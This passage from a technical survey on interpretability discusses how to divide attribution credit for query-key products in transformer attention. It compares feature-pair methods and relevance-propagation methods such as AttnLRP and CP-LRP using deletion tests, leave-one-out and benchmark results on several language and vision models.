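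$$z_s z_t\,\big(f_t^{\top} O_h V_h f_s\big)\, a_h$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices and $a_h$ is its attention weight between the two positions. They link features only in adjacent layers, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. The cost is that links through the model's other layers are no longer linear, so they may describe only the prompt under study.

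The graph still holds the attention weights constant. Each link has the same strength as before but now comes with a list of feature pairs for each important head. The method therefore doesn't express the query's and key's contributions in the same units as the value's contribution to the answer.

### What the pairs revealed

In the passage about Aunt Sally, the earlier graph couldn't show how Claude 3.5 Haiku found the name. The feature pairs suggest that the heads that find it attend both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles. An earlier set of heads sets this up by moving information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", through a match between first-name features and features for titles that precede names.

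Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only where the important heads computed their keys. The model stopped answering "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. When they also froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads had been compensating.

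A single attention score can contain several unrelated matches. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", features for "Mary" matched features for "the token after Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross terms between the two kinds of feature were small. Dividing the score into one share for the query and one for the key would have merged these two reasons for attending to "Sue".

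In the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, key-side features for a correct answer interacted with the query's bias term, so the heads tended to attend to correct answers whatever the query. The tendency was stronger when the query also contained features for answering a multiple-choice question. It remained partly unclear how the model had recognized 1945 as correct, because error terms hid what other tokens contributed.

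The best example in favor of keeping the query-key product whole comes from asking a model whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads responded to agreement between the object and the color, and another set responded to disagreement. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of the agreement heads and lowered those of the disagreement heads, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's color and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Strengthening "red" and weakening "yellow" on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A fixed share of the credit for "banana" could not express this interaction, because the word's effect on a score changes sign with the color.

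In a French prompt for the opposite of "petit" (small), suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made the model produce synonyms instead. These interventions are good evidence that the leading pairs affect the model's behavior, but they don't show that the list is complete.

### Studying one head at a time

A head that selects answers in one prompt may do something else in other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying a head across many texts and viewing QK attributions for any two tokens.

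The attributions worked well for a head that helps with rhyme. At "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream". The leading query-key pair matched a feature for the vowel sound at the end of the current line with a feature for a line break after that sound. The value side copied the line break, so all the flexibility was in the match between query and key.

Another head joined the two tokens that make up each year from 1000 to 1999, such as "1" and "776" for 1776. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Explanations of single examples had not revealed this limit; the pairs for individual years made sense and seemed to cover the whole range.

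The pairs also helped to explain why a third head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", which looked like noise. The leading pair matched a query feature for Ivory Coast with a key feature for Zambia. An earlier head had moved the Zambian feature to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08, while the median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. In 98% of 185 test sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, the country's name attended most to the single foreign city. Luger and colleagues still consider this only part of what the head does, since many of its examples don't clearly fit the pattern.

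Luger and colleagues' experience suggests that a list of pairs is a good source of hypotheses about a head but not a general description of it. The head that selected the answer in the multiple-choice question used different features for sentiment labels and for dialogue, although the matches looked alike. They guess that the head has one general function, but they could not state it precisely enough to test it.

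### Finding the feature pairs

The terms depend on the features. If the query of 3 is the sum of 2 and 1 and the key of 4 is the sum of 5 and −1, the terms are 10, −2, 5 and −1. If a different autoencoder splits the same query into 4 and −1, the terms become 20, −4, −5 and 1. Both lists sum to 12, so we can't use completeness to decide which one describes the model better.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders learn to reproduce a model's vectors, including much that a particular head doesn't use. Bilinear sparse dictionary learning instead trains two sets of features together, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce the head's attention pattern. The features then don't need to capture differences among low scores, which the softmax turns into weights near zero. A second round of training learns a mask that switches off unnecessary feature pairs. In three layers of GPT-2 small, the mask removed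 more than 99.9% of about 69 million entries per layer, and the attention patterns remained close to the originals. Most of the removed entries belonged to features that had stopped activating, but the mask also removed 80% to 90% of the entries whose features still activated.

Lee and colleagues find directions for a chosen feature without training any new features. For each query, they take one key that matches it on the feature and one that doesn't, and keep everything else the same. They average the products of query and key coordinates over many examples and subtract:

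$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_+^{\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_-^{\top}\big]$$

Anything unrelated to the feature cancels. A standard matrix decomposition then splits $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, and the number of strong pairs shows how many dimensions the feature occupies.

They checked this on small attention heads trained to find the item that matched a query on two hidden attributes. As long as the head had enough dimensions for both attributes, the method recovered the correct number for each. Exchanging the corresponding parts of two keys moved all the attention from one item to the other. When the attributes needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the method no longer separated the two attributes.

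Some attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, occupied a single direction. Exchanging the parts of the keys in these directions moved much, but not all, of the attention to an item from another category, so the heads must also use other features.

In another task, the model read a text that placed nine objects in nine boxes, then had to say which box contained a particular object. The heads used both the object's position in the list, which took two or three dimensions, and its identity, which took nine or ten. Swapping both moved most of the attention.

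To attribute the scores, Lee and colleagues split each query into a part for list position, a part for identity and a remainder, and multiplied each part by the actual keys. The three results sum to the score, and the remainder's result shows how much of it the two features leave unexplained. Because the keys are held fixed, this method divides the score among parts of the query, not among pairs of query and key features. If the directions for position and identity overlap, the shared part goes to whichever feature is removed first, which Lee and colleagues chose to be list position because it has fewer dimensions.

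The main limitation is that someone has to know which feature to look for. An autoencoder can find a pair nobody expected, such as Ivory Coast and Zambia, but its features are less certain to match the units the head uses.

### When single shares cannot be faithful

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, give a mathematical argument for reporting groups. They ask how well single shares can predict the effect of removing any set of inputs. For the product of 3 and 4, there are three possible removals: the query, the key, or both. Each lowers the output by 12. If the shares are $A_q$ and $A_k$, the total error is

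$$|12 - A_q| + |12 - A_k| + |12 - A_q - A_k|$$

No choice of shares brings the total error below 12. The equal split is wrong only for the single removals, by 6 each, and leave-one-out is wrong only for the joint removal, by 12. Giving all the credit to one factor also results in a total error of 12, so we can't use this test to choose among the three.

You, Qu and colleagues prove a lower bound on this error for products of any number of factors. They calculated the bound for 2 to 20 factors, where it fits an exponential curve, and they conjecture that the curve continues beyond 20. The number of possible removals also grows exponentially, so the average error per removal is much smaller than the total. With 20 factors, the smallest possible total is about 185,000 times the output, but with more than a million removals, the average is about 18% of the output. With two factors, the smallest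 possible average is a third of the output.

Crediting the query and key as a group removes the error. If the group is assigned a contribution of 12, and removing either or both members cancels it, the prediction is correct in all three cases. You, Qu and colleagues prove that a polynomial needs at most one group for each distinct set of inputs it multiplies together. They use this result to justify a network that learns which inputs to group and predicts by adding the groups' weighted scores.

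Their theorem supports reporting interactions, but not limiting them to pairs. Without a softmax, a query of 2, a key of 3 and a value of 4 form one group of three with an output of 24. A table of pairs still has to divide that output among the three pairs, for example as 8, 8 and 8. QK attributions avoid this only because they explain the attention score, which doesn't include the value.

### From a score to the output

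A feature pair can contribute a lot to a score without affecting the attention weights, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. If we ignore normalization and rotary encoding, the terms that pair a query feature with the key's bias cancel, as BERT's key bias does, but those that pair the query's bias with a key feature don't, since key features differ between positions.

It is therefore safer to compare a pair's contributions at two positions. The ratio of two attention weights is

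$$\frac{a_j}{a_m} = e^{s_j - s_m}$$

so a pair that adds 2 to the score at position $j$ and nothing at position $m$ multiplies the ratio by about 7.4. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but they have to look for the important competitors by hand. Luger and colleagues note that studying one query and one key at a time would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B", which a head can implement by giving A higher scores.

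### Turning pairs back into shares

Many tasks need one number for each part, for example to decide which tokens or heads to test first. Baniecki and colleagues prove that their pairwise explanations convert into single shares by the formula

$$A_i = e_i + p \sum_{j \ne i} e_{ij}$$

where $e_i$ is the effect of token $i$ alone, $e_{ij}$ is its interaction with token $j$, and $p$ is the probability that each token stays visible when they hide tokens at random. For an interaction of 12 and no single effects, $p = 0.5$ gives the equal split of 6 and 6. With $p = 0.7$, which they also use because it keeps the inputs more realistic, each participant gets 8.4 and the total is 16.8. As $p$ approaches 1, the shares approach leave-one-out's 12 and 12. Choosing how to merge the pairs thus brings back the conflict between completeness and leave-one-out.

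Merging can also hide strong interactions. Suppose two query features and two key features are active, each matching pair adds 5 to the score, and each mismatched pair subtracts 5. Each feature is in one matching pair and one mismatched pair, so all four shares are zero.

Researchers often have to rank tokens before computing their interactions because there are too many pairs. An image of 196 patches with a caption of 30 tokens has 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues suggest keeping the 72 tokens with the largest individual shares and computing only the 2,556 interactions among them. A token whose matches and mismatches cancel would have a share near zero, so this filter could discard it before anyone looked at its interactions.

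## What experiments show about the competing rules

Several ways of dividing credit for a product remain defensible, so researchers also compare attribution methods on trained models. Nobody knows the correct shares for a real model, so each test measures a substitute, such as how the output changes when tokens are removed. Each substitute favors a particular way of dividing the credit.

### What each test assumes about a product

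Suppose a model reads three tokens, A, B and C, and outputs $AB + C$. The product $AB$ equals 12 and C equals 8, so the output is 20. Deleting a token sets it to zero.

A deletion test ranks the tokens by their shares and deletes them one at a time. The output should fall quickly when the most relevant tokens are deleted first and slowly when the least relevant are. Plotting the output for each order gives two curves, and a common score is the area between them. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the tokens, which produces the same two curves in reverse. Only the ranking affects the score, so a method can score well without satisfying completeness.

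Another test measures the correlation between a method's shares and the leave-one-out scores, which are 12, 12 and 8 here. The table compares three divisions on both tests. The difference is the sum of the outputs when the least relevant tokens are removed first, minus the sum when the most relevant are removed first.

| Shares of A, B and C | Outputs, most relevant first | Outputs, least relevant first | Difference | Correlation with leave-one-out |
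|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split: 6, 6, 8 | 12, 0, 0 | 8, 8, 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Product's credit all to A: 12, 0, 8 | 8, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Leave-one-out: 12, 12, 8 | 8, 8, 0 | 12, 0, 0 | −4 | 1 |

The equal split gets the best deletion score and the worst possible correlation with leave-one-out. The deletion result is not an accident of these numbers. Let $n$ be the number of tokens and $r_i$ the rank of token $i$, where 1 is the most relevant. Suppose A ranks above B. Their joint effect $P$ survives $n - r_B$ deletions when the least relevant tokens go first and $r_A - 1$ when the most relevant go first, so it adds $P(n + 1 - r_A - r_B)$ to the difference. The two ranks enter this expression in the same way, which is equivalent to giving each token half of $P$. Adding up all single and pair effects gives

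$$D = \sum_i A_i\,(n + 1 - 2r_i)$$

where $A_i$ is the token's own effect plus half of every pair effect it belongs to. $D$ is largest when the ranking follows $A_i$. The area between the curves therefore favors the equal split whenever effects involve at most two tokens and the deletions use the attribution's baseline. If a test deletes only the most relevant tokens first, it favors giving all the credit to one factor, because deleting the second factor of a product that is already zero wastes a step.

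Agreement with leave-one-out can't show how a product should be divided, because leave-one-out credits both factors in full. If a product is worth 12, leave-one-out gives each factor 12, while an even split gives each 6. Correlation ignores overall scale, so the even split would score as well as full credit if every effect were a product of two factors. When a network mixes products with effects that come from a single factor, methods that overcount the products score higher.

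Other tests use evidence that people have marked in the text, such as the subject that determines whether a verb is singular or plural. They assume that the model relied only on this evidence. Suppose a head's query comes from the last word before the verb, and its key and value come from the subject. For the product of 2, 3 and 4, CP-LRP assigns all 24 units of credit to the subject, AttnLRP assigns it 18, and the Shapley value over tokens assigns it 12. A test that measures the fraction of credit on the marked word would rank CP-LRP first and the Shapley value last, even though the head also needed the query.

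Activation patching is a form of leave-one-out that takes its baseline from another prompt instead of a blank input. If one head supplies the query that another head uses to find a name, patching either can remove the whole effect, so both can get full credit.

### Llama 2 and vision transformers

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues ran deletion tests on Llama 2 7B, replacing token embeddings with zeros. On IMDB film reviews, the area between the curves was 2.50 for AttnLRP, 1.72 for CP-LRP and 1.23 for integrated gradients. On next-word prediction in Wikipedia articles, the scores were 10.93, 7.85 and 4.05.

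From a zero baseline, integrated gradients and AttnLRP both split a single product equally, so the gap between those two methods must have other causes. Achtibat and colleagues blame noisy gradients in deep networks. The gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP could come from the product rule, but the two methods also treat the softmax differently. An ablation that replaced CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's in one type of layer after another helps to separate the causes:

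| Where AttnLRP's rules apply | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Attention and gated feed-forward layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| Attention, gated layers and routing | – | – | 0.96 | – |

The Llama 2 columns give deletion scores. The other columns give the fraction of questions for which the highest-ranked token was part of the marked answer. Mixtral has routing layers, which use a softmax to choose among several feed-forward networks. Flan-T5 has no routing layers and, as Achtibat and colleagues describe it, no gated layers.

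About half of the improvement on Llama 2 came from outside attention. A gated feed-forward layer computes two numbers from the same vector, turns one into a gate and multiplies it by the other. Achtibat and colleagues' extension of CP-LRP freezes the gate, while AttnLRP gives each factor half the credit. These layers have no softmax, so the increases from 2.09 to 2.50 and from 9.49 to 10.93 isolate the effect of the product rule and are good evidence that halving the credit ranks tokens better here than freezing the gate.

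The result may not carry over to attention. Both factors in a gated layer come from the same position, so the split does not divide credit between the token that supplies the query and the token it attends to. The attention step, from 1.72 to 2.09, does involve that division, but it changes the product rule and the softmax rule together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

In vision transformers, a change unrelated to products made much more difference than the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. Credit in these models tends to be noisy, and Achtibat and colleagues reduced the noise with a rule for linear layers that gives extra weight to terms with the same sign as the output. On ImageNet photographs, this rule raised CP-LRP's deletion score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP with the same rule scored 6.19. AttnLRP also led narrowly in two larger models, by 7.17 to 6.97 and by 6.06 to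 5.99.

Smoothed AttnLRP improves on the original CP-LRP by 3.66, but the attention rules account for only 0.13 of that improvement. A grid search gave the same smoothing settings for both methods here, but Achtibat and colleagues warn that other models may need different ones.

### BERT and leave-one-out

A 2025 study by You and colleagues compared the same methods on BERT, using short sentences from film reviews (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). For leave-one-out, they hid one token at a time from the attention heads and recorded the change in the score of the predicted class.

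| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much more closely than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has the better deletion score. On IMDB, the two methods agree with leave-one-out about equally, and CP-LRP has the better deletion score, which is the reverse of the 2024 result on Llama 2. Among other differences between the experiments, BERT has no gated feed-forward layers, where AttnLRP gained much of its advantage in Llama 2, and You and colleagues deleted IMDB tokens in blocks of 16.

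Leave-one-out did worse on the IMDB deletion test than either relevance method, with less than half of CP-LRP's score. This would be expected if many words interact or repeat one another's information, because the effects of removing words one at a time then don't predict the effect of removing many together. Leave-one-out is therefore a reasonable ground truth for questions about removing one word, but not for ranking words in a long review.

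The conflict between completeness and leave-one-out doesn't fully explain integrated gradients' near-zero correlation. Integrated gradients did poorly on both tests, and CP-LRP, which also aims at completeness, reached a correlation of 0.52.

You et al. started from AttnLRP and froze the attention weights in some of BERT's 12 layers to find where the difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP arises. On SST, freezing only the first six layers raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.29. Freezing only the last six raised it to 0.55, slightly more than freezing all 12. Among single layers, freezing layer 10 had the largest effect, raising the correlation to 0.32.

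The pattern was different on IMDB, where freezing the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30. Freezing the last two layers lowered the correlation to 0.20, even though it improved the deletion score from 6.36 to 6.67.

You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. Their results are consistent with this, but freezing a layer also sends all the credit to the values instead of half, and they acknowledge that both changes contribute to the gap between the methods. The product rule can also cause disagreement on its own, as it did in their networks for handwritten digits, which had no softmax. One could separate the causes in BERT by giving the values half the credit and discarding the other half before it reaches the softmax. Comparing this version with AttnLRP would test the softmax rule, and comparing it with CP-LRP would test the effect of halving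 the values' credit.

### Finding the subject of a verb

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* uses about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The methods divide the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. An automatic parser marks the subject, and one measure counts how often at least one of the two highest-ranked tokens belongs to it:

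| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient size | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.688 | 0.775 | – | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT large | 0.560 | 0.641 | – | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.867 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.885 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
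| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.614 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit also freezes the attention weights but doesn't trace the output of feed-forward layers back to earlier tokens. It was the best method on GPT-2, while AttnLRP was clearly the best on Llama. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on BERT but worse on GPT-2.

The researchers could not explain why the order depends on the model family. Given the earlier ablation, gated layers may account for part of AttnLRP's lead on Llama, but they can't account for the reversal between BERT and GPT-2, because neither model has them. These results show that crediting queries and keys does not always identify the relevant words better.

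On Llama 3.2 1B, the fraction of positive credit that fell on the subject was 0.387 for AttnLRP and 0.221 for CP-LRP. This is stronger evidence for AttnLRP than the scores alone indicate, because any credit given to the token that supplied the query counts as a mistake. On GPT-2 small, CP-LRP scored higher, with 0.367 against 0.318 for AttnLRP.

The choice of measure and the accuracy of the subject labels can matter as much as the method. On another measure, which requires every token outside the subject to have zero or negative credit, all the relevance methods did worse than random shares. An earlier version of the benchmark labeled the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small for how highly it ranked the subject was about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with the correct ones.

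### Retrieval tasks and internal components

In a more recent experiment that included longer prompts, Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with AttnLRP on 13 sets of retrieval and reasoning problems for the model Qwen3-8B. In their deletion test, they replaced the highest-ranked tokens with end-of-sequence tokens in 20 steps and measured the area under the curve, where lower is better. DeltaTrace did better on 12 of the 13 sets. In the other set, the model has to retrieve the values for eight keys hidden among distractors.

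| Task | Deletion, AttnLRP | Deletion, DeltaTrace | Evidence found, AttnLRP | Evidence found, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with two keys | 0.196 | 0.072 | 21.5% | 67.2% |
| Retrieval with eight keys | 0.377 | 0.429 | 7.6% | 13.6% |
| HotpotQA | 0.155 | 0.028 | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH | 0.368 | 0.232 | – | – |

For the retrieval tasks, the evidence columns give the fraction of marked evidence that falls in the top 10% of tokens. On the eight-key task, DeltaTrace found more of the evidence despite its worse deletion score. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, DeltaTrace had the better deletion score, but AttnLRP found all the supporting sentences in one more of the 48 examples.

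DeltaTrace's advantage is large enough to make it a good choice for such prompts, but it provides little evidence about how to divide an interaction, because both methods split the interaction term of each product equally. They differ in their baselines, their softmax rules and their treatment of normalization. The test also replaces tokens with the end-of-sequence tokens that DeltaTrace uses as its baseline, which favors DeltaTrace over a method that implicitly compares everything with zero.

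*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for attributing credit to internal components on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark keeps a model's highest-ranked components, replaces the activity of the rest with their activity on another prompt, and measures how much of the original answer remains. The paper's own method learns a ranking by gradient descent, varying the number of components kept at each step. It scored 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, against 1.95 for the next best entry.

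AttnLRP's rankings were close to those of the learned method and of direct activation patching. The weaker gradient methods' rankings differed from the learned ranking mainly for feed-forward blocks, not attention heads. This fits the Llama 2 ablation, where much of AttnLRP's advantage came from feed-forward layers. But the benchmark ranks each head as a whole, without dividing its credit among query, key and value. The product rule matters only when credit passes back through a later head, so the benchmark is a weak test of that rule.

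Integrated gradients did much better in tests on components than in the tests on tokens. Arora and colleagues introduced a measure of how few components are enough to preserve the correct answer, because the benchmark's main score depends mostly on large sets of components and even a random ranking scores about 0.25. On the new measure, integrated gradients came close to the learned method and sometimes beat it. Its baseline in this setting comes from a matched prompt rather than zeros.

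### Changing only the split

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* comes closest to testing the product rule inside attention, because it varies how credit is split among the query, key and value paths without changing its softmax rule. If the value gets a fraction $p$ of the credit, the query and the key get $(1-p)/2$ each. In the main experiment, $p$ also set the content path's share in gated feed-forward layers, so that experiment tests both kinds of product together. Other runs varied the split in attention alone or in the gated layers alone.

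The researchers ranked tokens and components for factual statements, then measured how far the probability of the correct word fell without the top-ranked items and how much of it remained with only those items. Token rankings were best when the content paths got 50% to 70% of the credit. Component rankings were best when those paths got about 20%, and declined sharply above that.

For tokens, the best range for the value's share of the credit includes AttnLRP's 50% but not CP-LRP's 100% or UNPACK's one third. For components, the best setting gives most of the credit to the queries, keys and gates. No fixed split was therefore best for both, so the researchers chose 50% as a compromise, which also held up on other tasks.

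The 50% to 70% range also shows the limits of reasoning from a single product. When token A supplies the query and token B supplies the key and the value, the area between the deletion curves for that product favors equal credit for A and B, which would require $p = 0$. In a real model, a head that loses the query still outputs an average of the values instead of zero, and other heads and layers also supply information.

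At the default setting, the method's scores for 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.80 with those from activation patching. The test used 200 sentences that the model had to complete with the right name. Among heads with a noticeable effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and every score had the same sign under both methods. The rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

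That agreement supports using the method to find important heads, but it doesn't show that the default split is right, because patching gives full credit to every head in a chain. The benchmark of component rankings has a weakness too. On the same kind of sentences, ranking components by the activation size of attention heads scored 92.9, compared with 86.9 for Layer-wise Target Propagation. Keeping only a few top components could also raise the probability of the right name above 140% of its normal value, because the components that usually lower it were missing.

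The best value of $p$ also depends on the softmax rule. Giving the query and key paths 80% of the weight may partly compensate for the credit they lose at the softmax. If the softmax rule preserved more of that credit, the best split for components could be closer to even.
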